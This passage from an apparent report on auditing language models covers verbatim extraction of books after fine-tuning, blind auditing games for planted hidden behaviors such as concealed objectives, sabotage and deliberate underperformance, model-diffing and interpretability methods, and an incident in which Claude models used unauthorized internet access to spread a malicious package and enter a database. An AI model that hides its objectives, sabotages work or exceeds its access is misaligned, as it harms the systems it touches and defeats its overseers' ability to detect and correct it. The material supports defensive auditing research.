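In one set of experiments, the researchers trained the models on some of an author's books and tested them on another book by the same author. In the other, they trained the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Average coverage was 35% in the first set and 49% in the second. Coverage reached 85 to 90% for some books, and the longest unbroken copies were more than 460 words long.

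If a model fine-tuned on Murakami's novels recites *Twilight*, it must have learned that text earlier, because the novels do not contain it. Fine-tuning on out-of-copyright books recovered about as much text, while synthetic stories recovered much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real literary prose reactivates what the model memorized in pretraining.

The same study also tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, at three stages of training. The base model reached 92% coverage and produced copies of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the version trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuning that version raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. This fits the idea that chat training suppresses memorized text and later training revives it.

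Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026) argues that the coverage figures are invalid, partly because the matches they count can be too short. Claims of extraction usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, whereas any fluent writer might produce a five-word run such as "two cups on the table". A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, and a match in any one of them counts. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output copied more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was supposed to reconstruct.

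The prompts may also reveal the text, since a summary half as long as the original and in the same order supplies the names, the events and many of the distinctive words. Removing five-word runs that appear in the prompt doesn't solve this. If the summary mentions that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a capable model can write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book.

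Cooper's third objection is that Liu and colleagues did not run the same procedure on a book the models had never seen. Their experiment with synthetic stories changed the fine-tuning data but still tested books that the models had probably trained on. It also produced sizable scores, such as 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* for GPT-4o fine-tuned on these stories, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, though the longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues had described the experiment's result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper argues that if 19.4% coverage counts as almost no extraction in this experiment, the same score elsewhere cannot show that a model reproduced a fifth of a book.

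The November 2026 version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't cite Cooper's note, but it addresses some of these points. Its abstract no longer describes the result with synthetic stories as near zero, as Liu and colleagues' ICML abstract did. It also adds a control for coincidence, which compares each book with outputs that the models wrote from summaries of an unrelated book. These outputs covered 11.1% of the book on average. Chance five-word matches therefore produce a substantial score, almost a third of the average in the same-author experiments, but one far too low to explain 85%.

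The control doesn't test the second objection, because its outputs came from summaries of a different book, which could not give away the wording of the book under comparison. Cooper's proposed control would measure coincidence and leakage together by using a book published after the models' training and prompting them with summaries of that book's own excerpts.

Liu and colleagues also tested for leakage by comparing how closely each summary resembled its excerpt with the longest run that any output copied from the book. They found practically no correlation across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, which helps to show that the summaries don't explain the long copies. This is weaker evidence about the five-word matches, because the length of an excerpt's longest run is a poor measure of how many short ones it has.

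The long copies survive all three objections, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. A run of 460 words is about 610 tokens. Even if the prompt gave every token a 90% chance of being right, the probability of the whole run would be about 10⁻²⁸. Each model generated about 2.4 million outputs, far too few to produce such a run by luck.

Some of the copied text is also hard to attribute to the prompts, because it came from a different part of the book than the summary described. Unless a book repeats itself, a summary of one scene doesn't supply the wording of another. Among copied runs of more than 20 words, the share from a different part of the book was 39.9% for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

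Fine-tuning can therefore make a model reproduce long passages from its pretraining text, but how much of a book it can recover is uncertain. For a very popular book, 85% is not implausible, since Llama 3.1 70B can recite almost all of Harry Potter. But the five-word score cannot establish that figure, and a score of 20% or 30% for a less popular book may reflect little or no memorized text.

High coverage also would not give a user a readable copy, because the matching runs are scattered among invented text. A user would need the original book to write the summaries and pick out the matches. Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

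The long copies show that the models trained on the text, but the text may not have come from a complete book. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web pages for the longest runs. About 90% of the very longest runs did not appear there word for word. But when they ignored differences in case and punctuation, only about 13% of runs over 150 words were missing from both collections. They still think some of the developers probably used pirated copies, since 80 of their 81 test books appear in at least one of two well-known pirate collections.

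An auditor who tests only the finished chat model can miss text that comes back after further training. The hospital would face this problem if it trained its model to withhold patients' names and then let another department or an outside company fine-tune it again. Popular books appear many times in training data, so these experiments don't show whether a letter that appears only a few times would return as easily. The hospital could find out by planting canaries, training the model to withhold them, fine-tuning a copy on unrelated letters, and repeating the extraction test on that copy.

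## Testing whether auditors can find a behavior hidden by fine-tuning

An extraction test starts with a passage the auditor already has. If the hospital's model has learned to play down side effects, the auditor has no such passage and may not suspect the behavior. Researchers measure how well auditors find hidden behaviors by running blind tests called auditing games. One team fine-tunes a behavior or a false fact into a model. Another team investigates the model without knowing what the first team planted, then reports what it found. The first team then checks whether the report is correct.

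### Human teams and automated agents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model learned to seek high scores by acting on these claims, and further training taught it to conceal this. Three of four research teams identified the hidden objective.

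People who know the answer cannot play again, so a game like this yields only a few results. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore repeated it with agents, which are language models that choose and carry out their own steps. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognize which report was right. The 13% and 42% success rates may be too high for other models, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent.

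The most useful tools in Anthropic's test were methods for reading the model's internal activations and a search through its training data. The hospital could use both on its own model, but an outside auditor often has neither the letters nor the weights.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included models that weren't trained to sabotage, which made it possible to measure false alarms. A test with only one model, trained to misbehave, can't do that. They used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. The researcher classified all five correctly, which coin flips would achieve one time in 32.

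The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but its summary and average scores obscured these findings because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An auditor who looks only at averages could likewise miss a hospital model that plays down side effects in one letter out of a hundred.

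These saboteurs had no training in concealment. A 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues was harder. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors had to find the two of five models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and that they classified only one of the five correctly.

### AuditBench

Results from one or two planted behaviors say little about auditing in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model agrees with users even when they are wrong, for example, and another favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways:

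- **Transcripts:** 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents:** 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which the behavior came to light.

The hospital's letters resemble the transcripts, since they would demonstrate a habit of playing down side effects without ever describing it.

At first, the document-trained models described their behavior in response to probing prompts about 51% of the time, and the transcript-trained models about 9%. The researchers collected these confessions, rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and trained half of the models further on only the rewritten answers. For the other half, they also used an algorithm called KTO to make the original confessions less likely, which reduced the confession rate to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained ones. In suitable scenarios,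 all 56 models still showed their behavior more often than the original Llama did.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model under test, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behavior. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on every model.

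Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. The agent can supply the beginning of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue raw text without the chat format (text completion). In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, another language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent receives all the results together.

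| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an agent that holds long test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states | 22.3% |

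Scaffolded text completion led mainly because of its results on the document-trained models. It identified the behavior in 86.6% of runs on those without KTO and 82.6% on those with it. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% for document-trained models without KTO to 22.2% for transcript-trained models with it. On this last group, the hardest, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

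White-box tools, which read or change a model's hidden states, helped noticeably only on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models without KTO, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on KTO-trained models.

Some behaviors were nearly impossible to find without the right tool. One model gave exclusively positive feedback, but only to users who said they were Anthropic researchers. The chat-only agent rarely discovered this. With scaffolded user sampling, the model itself wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. For the models trained without KTO, the agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained model.

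### Good evidence that does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When given plain text completion, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models.

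A tool could also distract the agent. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it sent the model about a third as many prompts as in chat-only runs, and in half of the Petri runs it used those prompts to follow up Petri's ideas. This improved the detection of models that defer to users, from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But the agent identified concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without Petri. Honesty steering caused a different problem by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

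An auditor can find relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into components that often match recognizable topics, found a component for the format of competitive programming problems. The auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

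A newer agent would probably use the tools better, so the percentages are not an upper limit for automated auditing. Still, they suggest that a vendor's demonstration on known cases is poor evidence that a tool will help the hospital find an unknown one.

### Comparing the model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. This is called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple method that needs no guess about the training data:

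1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. For each of the first five tokens, take the hidden state from the middle layer of each model and subtract the original model's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average these differences over all the texts, separately for each position j:

δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

4. Decode the average, by inserting it into a prompt designed to make the model name the word that a hidden state represents.
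5. Steer with it, by adding a multiple of it to the hidden states while the fine-tuned model answers unrelated questions.

Averaging largely cancels out the features specific to each web text, leaving a shift that fine-tuning added everywhere. For a model trained on false facts about baking, decoding this shift gave words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking a cake.

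They tested the method on 33 models from earlier research, including models with false facts, models trained on bad medical or financial advice, and models that hide a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded words and steered answers and could send five more prompts. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences did so for 39%. Specific details were harder to identify. The first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

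The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training. An auditor may therefore not need the exact model that fine-tuning started from.

### Why the test models may be too easy

Minder and colleagues suspect that the readable shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking even when processing unrelated text. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden states that lay along the shift with the original model's values. This made predictions of the fine-tuning texts worse in all three models they tried. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, as they would expect if the shift is overfitting.

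Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents on average no longer identified even the general subject. The models still learned the false facts, though sometimes less thoroughly.

Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and fine-tuning for a specialized field left a weaker trace than the test models showed. The researchers therefore caution that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to read. AuditBench has a similar limitation, although half the training data for its transcript-trained models was ordinary conversation.

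The hospital's letters share a subject, so this method might well reveal that the model trained on medical letters, which the hospital already knows. One department's habit could be much harder to see. A second model fine-tuned on letters from other departments might be a better reference, since subtracting it would cancel much of what all the letters have in common.

### Methods that need only output probabilities

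*Diff Mining*, by Kocher and colleagues, compares the models' logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is:

Δᵥ(x) = logit_tuned(v | x) − logit_original(v | x)

The method takes 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in each, records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how many of these 30,000 lists they appear in. A token can rank first even if it remains too improbable for the model ever to write, so this method can pick up weaker traces than steering can. It outperformed activation differences at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, including one with two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning text.

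They also tried it on a public replication of the game by Marks and colleagues. The highest-ranked tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the false claims concerned, and the tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. The results also depended on which ordinary text was used. Spanish and multilingual texts produced color words, which matched a claim about Spanish answers. However, the researchers already had a list of the claims to match tokens against, and an auditor without one would still have to work out what the model does with a token like "chocolate".

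Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, make the model write out what it learned. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, drops the chat format, starts from nothing or a single word such as "The", and chooses each token by a score that exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning:

score(v) = (1 + β) × log P_tuned(v) − β × log P_original(v)

Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of one word from 0.1% to 3%, while another word has a probability of 20% in both models. Ordinary sampling would pick the second word nearly seven times as often. With β = 1, the default, the relative weights become 0.03²/0.001 = 0.9 and 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2, so the first word is 4.5 times as likely as the second. To avoid promoting nonsense, the method excludes tokens less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's top token.

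The researchers tested five sets of false facts in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each combination of model and fact set, a language model summarized 50 generated texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two specific facts. The method averaged 4 or more for 16 of the 20 combinations. A method based on activation differences averaged 2.42 under the same grading and took about 170 times as long on the smaller models.

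Some of the recovered text came from a quirk in how the training documents were written. A Claude model wrote them and repeatedly used the same made-up expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, for unrelated subjects. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five sets, and the fine-tuned models wrote about her too. In the cake-baking set, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated texts. The output can therefore greatly exaggerate how common a detail was in training. If the hospital's model keeps naming a doctor or a patient, the hospital should check the letters before drawing conclusions about them.

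Brzozowski and colleagues used the same narrowly trained false-fact models as Minder and colleagues, so the caution about easy test models applies here too. In a further test on ten models fine-tuned for reasoning tasks, their method identified the training data for all ten but missed some details. Both output-based methods work without access to the weights, but they need detailed scores from both models. A service that returns only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens doesn't provide enough information for contrastive decoding.

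### Methods that use or change the weights

The weights themselves can also be compared. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts the original weight matrices from the fine-tuned ones and breaks each difference into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

W_tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

From this singular value decomposition, the auditor keeps only the strongest pattern, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, assuming that the implanted behavior is concentrated there. On AuditBench, this worked substantially better than earlier methods for document-trained models but hardly better than the baseline for transcript-trained ones. A second method, which amplifies differences in output scores, did equally well without using the weights. If the original model is unavailable, the second method can use a model with a safety prompt instead.

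In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), a different use of this decomposition did poorly at separating harmful from harmless fine-tuning, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.66 depending on the test set. Scores this low could not support a decision about one model.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning measures how readily a model learns a suspected behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already shows a behavior in some situations needs little training to show it everywhere. They write a few hundred blatant examples of the behavior and train on them for a short time, while allowing only a random 3% to 25% of the trainable weights to change. The result for a fraction p is:

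R(p) = behavior score after training the fraction p / behavior score after training all the weights

The auditor compares R for the suspect model with R for other models, or with R for behaviors the suspect model is unlikely to have. With too few trainable weights, no model learns anything, and with too many, every model learns the behavior.

The researchers tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Nobody planted this behavior, and a large automated search for revealing prompts had found it earlier. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

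The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the Qwen model they came from. All seven belonged to the group trained on transcripts and with KTO, on which most tools had failed. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behavior clearly, and they knew roughly what to look for. They did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behavior, and a positive result does not reveal what triggers the behavior.

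If the hospital suspects that its model plays down side effects, it could write a few hundred letters that do so and compare the model with one fine-tuned on other departments' letters. If it has no particular habit in mind, it would have to start with a method such as *Diff Mining* and hope that the list of tokens suggests one.

### A trait that the training data do not show

Auditors can miss a hidden behavior even if they read the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with some trait, such as a fondness for an animal, write lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a second model on those lists. The second model acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered the data to remove references to it. They did not observe the effect when the two models came from different base models.

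Someone who inspects such a dataset sees only numbers, but comparing the models can reveal more. Minder and colleagues applied their method to a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned a preference for cats in this way. The decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without prompting the model. They tested only one such model because they knew of no other public one with a reliable preference.

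Treutlein and colleagues may have seen the same effect. To create training examples, they gave a model secret instructions to sabotage Anthropic, then removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning before training another model on its replies. When they had one of the trained models continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. They offer subliminal learning only as a possible explanation, and some of their training examples contained open sabotage.

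A hospital that fine-tunes a model on synthetic letters faces this risk if the model that wrote the letters was built from the same base model. Staff could read every letter and find nothing wrong, and the fine-tuned model could still pick up an unwanted trait. The hospital therefore has to test the fine-tuned model as well as the data.

### Behaviors nobody planted

Because someone planted the behavior and knows what it is, the games can measure how often auditors miss it. On AuditBench, for example, the chat-only agent missed the planted behavior in 64.5% of runs. There is no such figure for behaviors that arise by accident, because nobody has a complete list of them. The miss rate for planted behaviors isn't a reliable estimate for accidental ones, which may be less concentrated or appear only in situations no auditor thinks to test.

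Anthropic reported a serious miss in a 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

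Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. When it later built a simulation with these features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incident as severe. This result provides little evidence about other kinds of behavior. The miss rate also cannot be estimated from one known miss, because the number of undiscovered behaviors is unknown.

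The hospital can test auditors by planting several habits in copies of its model and mixing these with unaltered copies, without telling the auditors which is which. It should plant the habits through example letters, mixed with ordinary ones, because AuditBench's models trained on documents were much easier to audit than those trained on examples. The results would indicate how often those auditors find habits of this sort and how often they raise false alarms. They would not cover a backdoor with a secret key, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved can escape every efficient test under certain assumptions, or a habit that appears only with a drug the auditors don't ask about.

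## Looking for memorized text inside the weights

Extraction tests require a prompt, and auditing games require someone to guess what to look for. Interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its outputs, might avoid both requirements. If researchers understood how a model stores text, the hospital could perhaps read its patients' details from the weights without first listing suspected passages. That would require parts of the model that people can interpret and a way to recover passages from them.

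### Neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts to read. Each neuron in an MLP layer (one of the layers that process each token separately) computes a single number, called its activation, from the token's hidden state. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state. This can make some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

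Single neurons often seemed to do unrelated jobs. In one image model, the same neuron reacted to car fronts and to the faces of cats. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents the features as overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons. For example, two numbers can represent three features if the features are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which the network can ignore because it is negative. If two features occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works best for features that rarely coincide.

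Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned instead to the components that sparse autoencoders find.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that appear to mix concepts turn out to have started with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

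Other results from 2026 support parts of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder components. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's coauthors Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

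The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Tracing how a large model produced one word therefore requires examining more neurons, even if each one is clear. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the hidden states that pass between layers but not in the neurons, where overlapping features would cause too much noise.

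An auditor may be able to interpret a neuron without learning which records the model retains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An auditor who saw only that the neuron adds "John" could not tell that the model retains either fact.

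Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. The hospital's model might similarly have a neuron for asthma and several that respond to parts of a patient's name. The diagnosis would be stored in how strongly these neurons affect one another, and the model would also use each neuron for many other patients.

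A description of a neuron also contains much less information than the neuron can hold. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights. If each weight can store 3.6 bits, the average Morris and colleagues measured in smaller models, the neuron can hold about 44,000 bits, while a one-sentence description contains a few hundred at most.

Interpretable neurons may be more useful for finding learned behaviors than memorized text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, a form of model diffing, and report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviors.

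### Tracing and editing known facts

An older approach starts with a fact that the researchers already know. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It works roughly like this:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record its hidden states.
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer predicts "Paris".
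3. Put back one of the original hidden states at a time, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. The researchers could change the model's answer by editing the weights of one such layer, which suggested that they had found where the model stored the fact.

Hase and colleagues undermined that interpretation in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict the layer where an edit works best. A hidden state may carry information that the model retrieved elsewhere, and a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. So even if an edit makes the hospital's model give a wrong diagnosis for a patient, the model may still store the right one. Tracing also requires the auditor to already know the patient's name and diagnosis.

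### How models store whole passages

A memorized passage is longer than a fact, so a model might store it differently. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) investigated this by continuing to train two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on the same data, except that they inserted new web passages into one copy's data. The other copy approximated how the first would behave if it had not been trained on those passages.

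Later checkpoints, which predict language better in general, memorized longer stretches of the inserted text. Most checkpoints also memorized natural passages better than the same tokens in random order. Shuffling should matter much less if a model simply stored a copy of each passage under a unique label. After a single exposure in a batch of 128 texts, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce, on average, at most 12 tokens of a natural passage and about 5 tokens of a shuffled one.

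Huang and colleagues then replaced hidden states one at a time with hidden states from unrelated text to find which ones trigger a memorized passage. The Stanford AI Lab summary of this work illustrates this with the first sentence of Harry Potter, which ends "thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the hidden state for the name "Dursley" at layer 9, but "much" depended only on the preceding words "thank" and "very". Prompts with a different surname or house number could produce the same ending, so the trigger was more abstract than the exact words.

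The model thus seems to store some words of a passage and predict the others as it would in any text. The researchers conclude that memorization is intertwined with general language ability. If they are right, the weights may not contain a complete copy of a letter. For a routine letter, the model may have stored little more than the details it could not have predicted, such as the diagnosis.

In *Guess or Recall?* (2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tried to separate text that a model recalls from text it can guess. They counted a 64-token passage from Pythia's training data as memorized if it passed the usual extraction test, in which the model must reproduce the second half when prompted with the first. An earlier taxonomy had divided memorized passages into three groups: those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a template, and the rest.

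To test whether such groups reflect different processes in the model, Dentan and colleagues trained small neural networks to sort passages by their attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The classifiers often confused the older groups. For the group they recognized worst, they had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 64.7%. The researchers got 89.0% with a simpler division:

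- **Not memorized:** the model does not reproduce the second half.
- **Guess:** the model reproduces it, but it follows a template or overlaps heavily with the first half.
- **Recall:** the model reproduces it and has no such help.

Fewer categories make the task easier, but the simpler division still scored higher after an adjustment for chance, at 83.6% compared with 63.7% for the best four-way alternative. The model relied mainly on its lower layers for guessed passages and on links between neighboring tokens in its last layers for recalled ones. The researchers tested only Pythia models and did not confirm these locations by switching layers off.

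This division could help the hospital discard false alarms, such as a list of normal findings that any model would complete. But the researchers assign the labels by comparing the model's output with a known training passage.

### Separating memorization by loss curvature

A newer method does not require a particular passage. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) examine how much a model's loss increases when its weights change slightly. The loss has high curvature in a direction if small weight changes in that direction quickly make predictions worse.

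Earlier research had found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues point out that this curvature is much lower when averaged over many texts. Suppose each of 1,000 passages depends on its own private direction, with a curvature of 100, and all of them also depend on one shared direction, with a curvature of 1. Averaged over the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the shared direction still has 1. Directions that look flat on average should therefore contain most of the memorized text.

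The method uses this to edit a weight matrix W:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. Record the inputs a to the matrix and the gradients g at its output.
2. Compute the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Together they approximate the curvature for the whole matrix, which would be far too large to compute directly.
3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, the independent directions along which inputs and gradients vary, and their eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ, which measure how much.
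4. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of simple components, each with an approximate curvature of λᵢμⱼ:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers edited three of the 32 layers and kept 60% of the curvature, without first identifying the text to be suppressed. Before the edit, the model recited nearly all of the test passages. Afterward, it recited 3.4% of those from its pretraining data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that has to train on examples of memorized text, did about as well on the pretraining passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations.

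The edit also damaged other abilities. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy in naming the heads of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy in naming the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose by 20%.

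The flat directions therefore mix recited text, rare facts and whatever the model uses for exact calculation. An auditor can remove these directions but cannot read individual passages from them. A patient's diagnosis resembles a rare fact, so the edit might well suppress it, but the researchers did not test models fine-tuned on private records.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to curvature. A simpler edit, which uses only the singular value decomposition of the weights, left 3.0% of the pretraining passages and 17.5% of the quotations in the same model, with slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

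The method also partly depends on candidate texts, because the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. They do not claim to have erased anything. When they varied which part of a passage served as the prompt, the average recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines a related measure in image generators, the curvature of the loss as the input image changes. Here too, curvature was more informative about the model as a whole than about single images. It helped determine when a model had started memorizing its training images, but not how many copies of a particular image the data had contained.

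### Training a model to keep memorized text apart

A developer could decide before training where memorized text should go, instead of searching for it in a finished model. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first showed why ordinary training makes the search hard. They trained models on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times, then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated ones. This damaged the model more than the same procedure did when the repeated texts contained strings of random tokens. A hospital that tests a removal method only on random canaries may therefore get an overly favorable result.

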